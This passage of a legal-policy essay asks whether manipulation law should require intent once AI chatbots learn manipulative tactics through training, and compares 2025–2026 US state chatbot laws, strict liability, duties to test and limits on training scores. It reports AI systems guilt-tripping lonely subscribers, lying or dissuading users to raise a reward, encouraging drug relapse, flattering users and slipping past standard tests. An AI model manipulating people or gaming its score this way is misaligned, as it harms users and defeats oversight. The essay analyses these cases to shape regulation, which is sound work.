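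Outsiders can get much less. Carroll and colleagues observe that researchers usually need the owner's permission to study a deployed system, and that owners rarely give it because the findings might embarrass them. Researchers can pose as customers, as De Freitas and colleagues did. This tells them how often a tactic appears, but not why. The subscriber has her own conversation, and in the EU she can request the personal data the company holds about her. But she can't see what the assistant said to anybody else, or how many people stayed after the plain process.

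The FTC can demand internal documents during an investigation, and a private plaintiff in an American court can request them once her lawsuit is under way. But she has to know enough to sue, which is difficult if the tactic was subtle. If the company bought its assistant from a software firm, that firm may have the reward specification and training logs while the company has the payment records, so an investigator might have to approach both. A regulator can also order a company to keep records of its tests, as the FTC did with Credit Karma.

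Sometimes the regulator has no comparison group, because the company moved all its customers to the assistant on the same day. The regulator could compare the months before and after, but if the company also cut its prices that spring, either change might explain why more people stayed. A new experiment would resolve this, but it seems wrong to expose more people to a tactic to prove that it is harmful. The company could instead switch the assistant off for a random half of the people who ask to cancel, which would provide a comparison group and spare those customers the tactic.

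## Should the law keep intent, and what could replace it?

Rules that require intent work well when a regulator has an email in which a manager asked for guilt trips, because that email makes most of those experiments unnecessary. When software has learned the guilt trips by itself, no such email exists, and the law must either let the company off or hold it liable on some other ground. American states have recently made different choices. Texas wrote intent into its AI law in 2025, while Oregon, Washington, New York and California have since passed laws on companion chatbots that mostly don't require it.

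### What intent does well

Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked. That distinction matters more in a law against manipulation than in a law against assault, because influencing people is usually acceptable, while kicking them is nearly always wrong. Suppose a nurse is kind to a dying man because he is dying, and a visitor is kind to him because he is rich. They may say the same things, and he may change his will in favour of either. If a court couldn't consider why they were kind, it would have trouble explaining what the visitor did wrong.

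An intent requirement also gives people fair warning. Anyone can obey a rule against intentional manipulation by not trying to manipulate people. Under an effect-based test, a company has to predict how its customers will react and how a court will judge those reactions.

A fraud conviction can send a trader to prison and end his career, and we normally think people deserve that only for something they chose to do. If nobody at a company chose the conduct, a heavy penalty falls on shareholders and employees who had no part in it.

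Free speech is another reason for caution, at least in the United States. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), it held that a state must prove at least recklessness to punish someone for a threat. People who fear liability for innocent mistakes say less than the law allows, and a chatbot's developer could easily react the same way. If the developer could be liable for any reply that leaves a lonely user too attached, its cheapest precaution is a chatbot that won't discuss loneliness, even with people the conversation would have helped.

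This last argument is weak when applied to the retention assistant's false statements, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. It is stronger for a companion app's conversations, which are hardly advertisements, and for questions that contain no false claim.

### What a company gains by not looking

Suppose, as before, that the assistant's appeals to loneliness bring in $60,000 a year, and that a $20,000 review of its conversations would find them. A company that does the review and stops the appeals ends up $80,000 worse off than one that never looks. Under a rule that requires intent, neither company is liable, so the first gets no legal benefit for its $80,000. A third company that does the review and keeps the appeals is the only one that could lose in court.

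The company also keeps money it would have to give up if a person had earned it the same way. A jury convicted Neil Phillips for pushing an exchange rate through a barrier. The owner of the benchmark agent gains $85,000 by much the same method, and can probably keep it under American securities law. This puts honest competitors at a disadvantage, since a firm that forbids its staff to plead with lonely customers will lose business to one whose software has learned to do so. Ayres and Balkin's principle that replacing a person with a program shouldn't lower anyone's legal duties partly addresses this.

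Intent matters for prediction as well as blame. Someone who means to kick a dog will probably do it again, and will adjust their aim if the dog moves, whereas someone who stumbled over it probably won't do so again. Optimisers are like the kicker because they also persist and adapt. When Williams and colleagues filtered out the conversations in which their booking assistant lied, it learned to talk users out of booking. Training will keep finding ways to raise the score as long as the scoring rule stays the same. So the reason for stopping intentional wrongdoers also applies to learned manipulation, even though the reason for blaming them may not.

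### Texas requires an aim

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm somebody else or commit a crime. The ban doesn't include financial loss, so it wouldn't cover the retention assistant even if its maker had planned every word.

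The intent requirement matters more for the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to return to drugs. If a Texas company's chatbot learned to do this with real people, it would be encouraging them to commit crimes, but the company would have aimed only at good ratings. A prosecutor might argue that a "manner" of deploying software can have an aim of its own, similar to how the European Commission reads "purposefully" in the AI Act. This reading seems strained, because the same Texas statute bans discrimination only when someone acts "with the intent" to discriminate, and unequal effects alone are not enough to show that intent.

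Other parts of the act fit badly with its intent requirement. The act presumes that defendants used reasonable care, although its ban on manipulation doesn't mention care. It also protects defendants from liability if they discover the violation through feedback or their own testing. That defence makes more sense for a rule that can be broken unintentionally, since a company can learn from testing that its chatbot encourages self-harm but can hardly learn that way that it intended this. An analysis of the bill for the Texas Legislature mentioned concern about AI that "may inadvertently" harm consumers, but the ban on manipulation doesn't cover inadvertent harm.

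The testing defence removes one bad incentive, because a company that tests for violations is legally safer than one that doesn't. Read literally, however, it also protects a company that finds a violation and does nothing about it.

### What the chatbot laws say about state of mind

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion-chatbot law, requires companies to tell people that they are talking to software if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. For users the company knows are minors, it must also provide reminders to take a break and measures against sexual content. An earlier version would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final law does not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls California's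 law the most limited of the first three companion-chatbot laws, and Washington's the most prescriptive.

The laws of 2026 do address manipulation. The table shows where each statute refers to somebody's state of mind.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Rule on manipulation | Words about state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | In force since January 2026 | Ban on encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | "Intentionally aims" |
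| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026; SB 1119 repeals its special duties towards minors | None | Company must know the user is a minor |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Signed in March 2026, in force from January 2027 | Reasonable measures against certain rewards and against guilt when a user wants to leave | "With the purpose of", for the rewards only |
| Washington HB 2225 | Enacted in 2026, in force from January 2027 | Reasonable measures against techniques that "cause" a prolonged emotional relationship | "Designed to", in three of eight examples |
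| California SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026, main duties from July 2027 | Reasonable measures against listed behaviour | None for the behaviour, but intent raises the penalty |
| New York S. 9051-B | Signed in October 2026, in force from January 2027 | Ban on features that produce listed outputs | None for the outputs |

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) refers to "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Three of its examples, which concern praise, isolation from family, and discouraging breaks, use the words "designed to". A company could argue that nobody designed the excessive praise its chatbot learned. But the examples follow the word "including", so a court could still apply the general phrase, which requires only causation.

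The example closest to the retention assistant covers simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, spend less time or delete an account, and it doesn't mention design. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has nearly the same rule, and also covers a chatbot that "otherwise" attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy. A company might argue that software can't attempt anything, but that would not help with the line about missing somebody, which the rest of the provision covers without requiring an attempt. Both legislatures were evidently thinking of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, and wrote rules that apply whether a developer scripted the farewells or training produced them.

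Where these statutes require a company to have known something, it is usually the user's age. In Oregon it is enough that the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor, and in Washington that the chatbot is directed to minors. A mental-state requirement is sensible for age because a company can check it before the conversation starts, but it can't know in advance what its software will learn to say.

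None of these rules on manipulation would help our subscriber, who is an adult. California's and Oregon's would not help a 16-year-old with the same subscription either, because they exclude chatbots used only for customer service. Washington excludes them too, unless they sustain a relationship over several conversations and produce replies likely to stir emotions. New York's exemption is narrower still, covering only chatbots that can't respond on topics outside customer service, so it presumably wouldn't cover an assistant that discusses a teenager's evenings.

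### Strict liability

These statutes, and the arguments about them, suggest several ways to replace intent.

| Replacement | What the company must do | What a regulator must prove | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Avoid the result, by whatever means | That the system produced the forbidden output or effect | Companies whose tactics are not on the list, or have effects too small to measure |
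| Liability for not correcting a known effect | Act on complaints and other warnings | That someone knew and left it alone | Companies that never looked |
| Negligence, with a duty to test | Test before release and monitor afterwards | That its precautions fell short | Careful companies whose tests missed the tactic |
| Limits on the objective | Train on a permitted score | Which score the company used | Companies whose systems learned manipulation from a permitted score |
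| Intent for crimes, effects for civil cases | Whatever the civil rule demands | Effects for an order or refunds, intent for a conviction | People who did not intend the manipulation escape conviction, but their company can still be liable |

New York has come closest to strict liability. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" and defines most of them by what the chatbot outputs. They include emotional appeals, flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and suggestions that the chatbot has human feelings. The bill would also bar chatbots from using personal matters that a child confided more than twelve hours earlier, which would make it much harder for them to learn whom to target. A company could argue that behavior its chatbot learned in training isn't a "design feature", but the definition covers features that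 generate such outputs "at any point" in a conversation.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation without showing that a reply changed what any child did. This avoids nearly all the difficulties of proving causation. A test based only on effects would be less likely to penalize harmless replies, but it would require experiments and records that regulators often lack.

One objection is that the list catches too much. Suppose a chatbot tells a girl that the opening line of her first short story is lovely. This might be flattery or deserved praise. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*,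 written before the bill passed, predicted that it would effectively ban minors from useful tools. A company facing a $25,000 penalty for each compliment might well decide to stop serving children.

More precise rules would solve much of the fair-warning problem. Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) made a similar complaint about Washington's definitions and recommended testable requirements based on concrete product features. A ban on simulating loneliness when a child says goodbye is fairly concrete, and a developer can test for it. A law can therefore give fair warning without requiring intent, if the legislature can describe the conduct. But a precise list won't cover new tactics that systems learn in training.

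Strict liability can also seem unfair to a company that did everything it reasonably could. That is a good objection to a heavy fine but a weaker one to a refund. American law already makes manufacturers pay for injuries from a bottle that left the factory flawed, however careful they were. A company that returns money it earned through manipulation isn't being punished either, because it loses only money it should not have had.

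But refunds alone would not make the company look for manipulation. If it never reviews its conversations, it keeps the $60,000 unless a regulator catches it, and then it only has to pay the money back, so at worst it breaks even. If it spends $20,000 on a review and stops the tactic, it loses $20,000 for certain. The review is worth paying for only if the company's expected liability without it exceeds $80,000, which is the $60,000 it would give up plus the $20,000 for the review. If regulators catch one such company in four, each company caught must pay more than $320,000, which means a penalty of over $260,000 on top of the refunds. Penalties that large would again raise the concern about punishing companies that were not at fault.

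### Knowing and doing nothing

A rule against leaving a known problem uncorrected avoids that worry, since it applies only to a company that had a chance to act. California's regulation on privacy interfaces already works partly this way. The company only has to respond when someone tells it about a problem, as the subscriber's daughter did, and doesn't have to predict what its software will learn.

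Texas gives companies an especially generous chance to fix violations. Its attorney general must notify a company of a violation and wait 60 days before suing, and can't sue at all if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents how, and changes its policies. Suppose a state used this procedure for subscriptions, and the assistant's appeals cost subscribers $5,000 a month. If nobody complains for a year and the company takes the full 60 days to comply, subscribers lose about $70,000 and the state recovers none of it. The procedure also seems odd next to an intent requirement, because somebody who deliberately set a chatbot to encourage crime would get two months to stop. The Texas act does set penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that can't be cured.

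The main weakness of a knowledge rule is that it gives companies an incentive not to find out. Legislators can reduce that incentive by making sure that warnings reach them. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use a companion chatbot in California will have to provide a public way to report incidents. The Texas attorney general must accept complaints online. A company with its own reporting channel will find it much harder to say that the daughter's letter never reached anyone important.

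Complaints still won't reveal every tactic, because the most effective farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested did not make people more willing to criticise the app. Someone has to look for the tactics that customers don't notice.

### A duty to test

Oregon and Washington both considered stricter rules before settling on something like negligence. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546* as introduced, an operator "may not cause" a chatbot to engage in the forbidden conduct. The final version requires "reasonable measures to prevent" it. The Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* originally required companies to prohibit manipulative techniques, but the later text requires reasonable measures. One draft of California's SB 1119, published by CalMatters (2026), imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. The final law omits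 that duty and keeps the more specific ones.

SB 1119 has the most detailed of these duties. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take steps that reasonably reduce them. If the company lets children use the chatbot, it must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from, among other things, claiming to feel emotions, flattering children excessively and discouraging them from taking breaks. Independent auditors will check compliance every two years, starting by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that even OpenAI supported the law.

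The European Union has imposed a similar duty on trading firms since 2018. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, using methods that ensure the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also monitor its trading for signs of manipulation. The benchmark agent's owner would defend itself under a scienter rule by saying that nobody intended the agent to buy shares at a loss, but under the testing rule that statement comes close to admitting a breach. A regulator can also act on poor testing before any client has overpaid.

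The regulation doesn't mention AI, but supervisors have begun to apply it to AI. In February, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a non-binding briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading, including how firms test their algorithms and what they outsource (ESMA, 2026). According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, ESMA expects firms to consider the influence of AI in their annual self-assessments.

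A duty to test, however, only helps if the tests can detect manipulation. A trading firm could run its agent for weeks in a simulated market and find no manipulation if the simulation left out the contract that makes manipulation profitable. Standard tests also showed little sign of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues' models had learned, so a company can do all the testing its lawyers asked for, file the results and still release a chatbot that manipulates 2% of its users.

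A legislature can address part of this by specifying in more detail what to test. SB 1119 requires companies that rely only on public benchmarks to explain why they did no other evaluation. This rule is useful because Zaman and colleagues found almost no relation between how manipulative models were in one task and in another. For the retention assistant, a serious test would compare what it says to people who mention loneliness with what it says to everyone else, and would repeat the comparison after each round of training. A company that retrains its chatbot every month could release 24 versions between two audits. A version needs a new risk assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that it materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. The company may not know whether it does until it has run the test.

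This should rarely be too expensive for small companies, because software needs a great deal of data to learn a subtle tactic from scratch, and a business with that much data can usually afford to examine some of it. A local gym with a few dozen cancellations a year would have too little data to train such an assistant. If it bought one, the software firm that trained it would have the data and should do most of the testing. The European Commission took a similar approach to trading firms, making their duties depend on the nature, scale and complexity of their business.

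A negligence rule still leaves some victims without a remedy. If the maker tested well but missed the tactic, it wasn't careless, even though the lonely subscribers paid. That is a good reason to combine a duty to test with refunds that don't depend on fault.

### Rules about the score

All of these rules deal with what the software learned. A legislature could instead regulate what the company trained it to do, as one provision of Oregon's law does. That provision covers rewards or affirmations that a chatbot delivers to a minor "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" the user spends with it. This still requires intent, but it is much easier to meet than a requirement of intent to manipulate. If engineers scored the chatbot on session length and it learned to give compliments on an irregular schedule, the score is good evidence of why it gives them. The company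 might reply that it had a purpose in choosing the score but none regarding the compliments. Oregon could have avoided that argument by directly regulating what companies score chatbots on.

A regulator can use a document to prove which score a company chose, without reading thousands of conversations or waiting until customers have lost money. In Texas, the attorney general can respond to a complaint by demanding a description of the system's purpose and "any metrics" the company uses to evaluate its performance. For the retention assistant, the company's answer would be a single line about payment on day 30.

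Critics object that every business optimises for something. A ban on maximising engagement would also cover a streaming service that commissions better films to get people to watch more. One far-reaching rule of this kind is California's AB 1709, signed on the same day as SB 1119. It requires social media companies either to remove features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for under-16s or to bar them from the service. According to Lecher, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged a veto, arguing that the law defined addictive features so broadly that it would amount to a ban on social media for under-16s.

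New York's law has a narrower rule, which forbids outputs that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company may still pursue engagement if the guardrails take priority, so the rule does little to restrict a company with few guardrails.

It may be better to require a score that tracks what customers want than to ban one that tracks what the company wants. In the earlier example, 18% of people stayed after the plain cancellation process and 27% after talking to the assistant, but most of the extra subscribers never used the service again. Suppose the company gave the assistant a point only if the person was still paying and had used the service in the following month. The plain process would then score 14.4% and the assistant 15.3%. The assistant's advantage would fall from 9 percentage points to 0.9, so training would be much less likely to favour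 appeals to loneliness over helpful replies.

The new score would have its own faults. The assistant might learn to badger people into opening the app once a month. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, seemingly a good measure of what people want, and the model learned to flatter them. No legislature can write a score that an optimiser can't exploit, so rules about objectives make manipulation less likely but can't replace rules about what the system does.

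Limits on use avoid some of this problem because they reduce the gain from manipulation. SB 1119's default settings limit a child to two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots, and to one hour at a time. A chatbot that has learned to make goodbyes difficult gains little when the child is about to be cut off anyway. But a parent can change these settings, and few adults would accept a law that limited their own time with chatbots.

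### Keeping intent for the worst penalties

The arguments for requiring intent mostly concern punishment and warning people what they may not do. They give little reason to oppose orders to stop the conduct or refund customers. A legislature could therefore keep the intent requirement for crimes and judge civil cases by effects, as the EU largely does for market manipulation.

American states already have civil rules of this kind in their general consumer laws. In October 2026, according to ABC News, eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. SB 1119 adds a scale of penalties, letting a prosecutor seek up to $5,000 for each affected child if the violation was negligent and up to $15,000 if it was intentional. For a chatbot that manipulated 2,000 children, the maximum would be $10 million for negligence or $30 million for intent.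 The law sets no penalty for a violation that was neither negligent nor intentional, although the attorney general can ask a court to stop it.

Civil penalties can be severe. A fine of 7% of turnover under the EU AI Act could hurt a company far more than many criminal convictions would, and the public is unlikely to notice which kind of court imposed it. The amount should therefore depend on fault even where liability doesn't. Refunds shouldn't require fault, because the company has no claim to the money. A penalty large enough to make testing worthwhile should require at least negligence, so that a company that tested properly and was unlucky doesn't have to pay it. If a manager knew about the tactic and kept it, the penalty should be much higher.

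Such a scheme would still miss many small losses unless a regulator acted on them together. Under SB 1119, a child who sues over financial harm must have lost more than $1,000. If a chatbot talked a teenager into paying $15 a month for four more months, the teenager could not bring that claim, even with clear evidence.

A prison sentence would still require intent, and some people who use optimisers deserve one. Suppose a manager wants the cancellation team to exploit lonely customers but doesn't dare put that in writing. He commissions a chatbot that he expects to find ways of doing it, rewards it only for keeping customers, and tells the engineers not to save the conversations. Although he never chooses the chatbot's words or learns what it said, he has acted in order to bring the manipulation about, and a criminal court should be able to convict him if prosecutors can prove why he chose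 that method. Their best evidence would be the instruction not to keep records, since a manager who expected the chatbot only to offer cheaper plans would have had no reason to give it.
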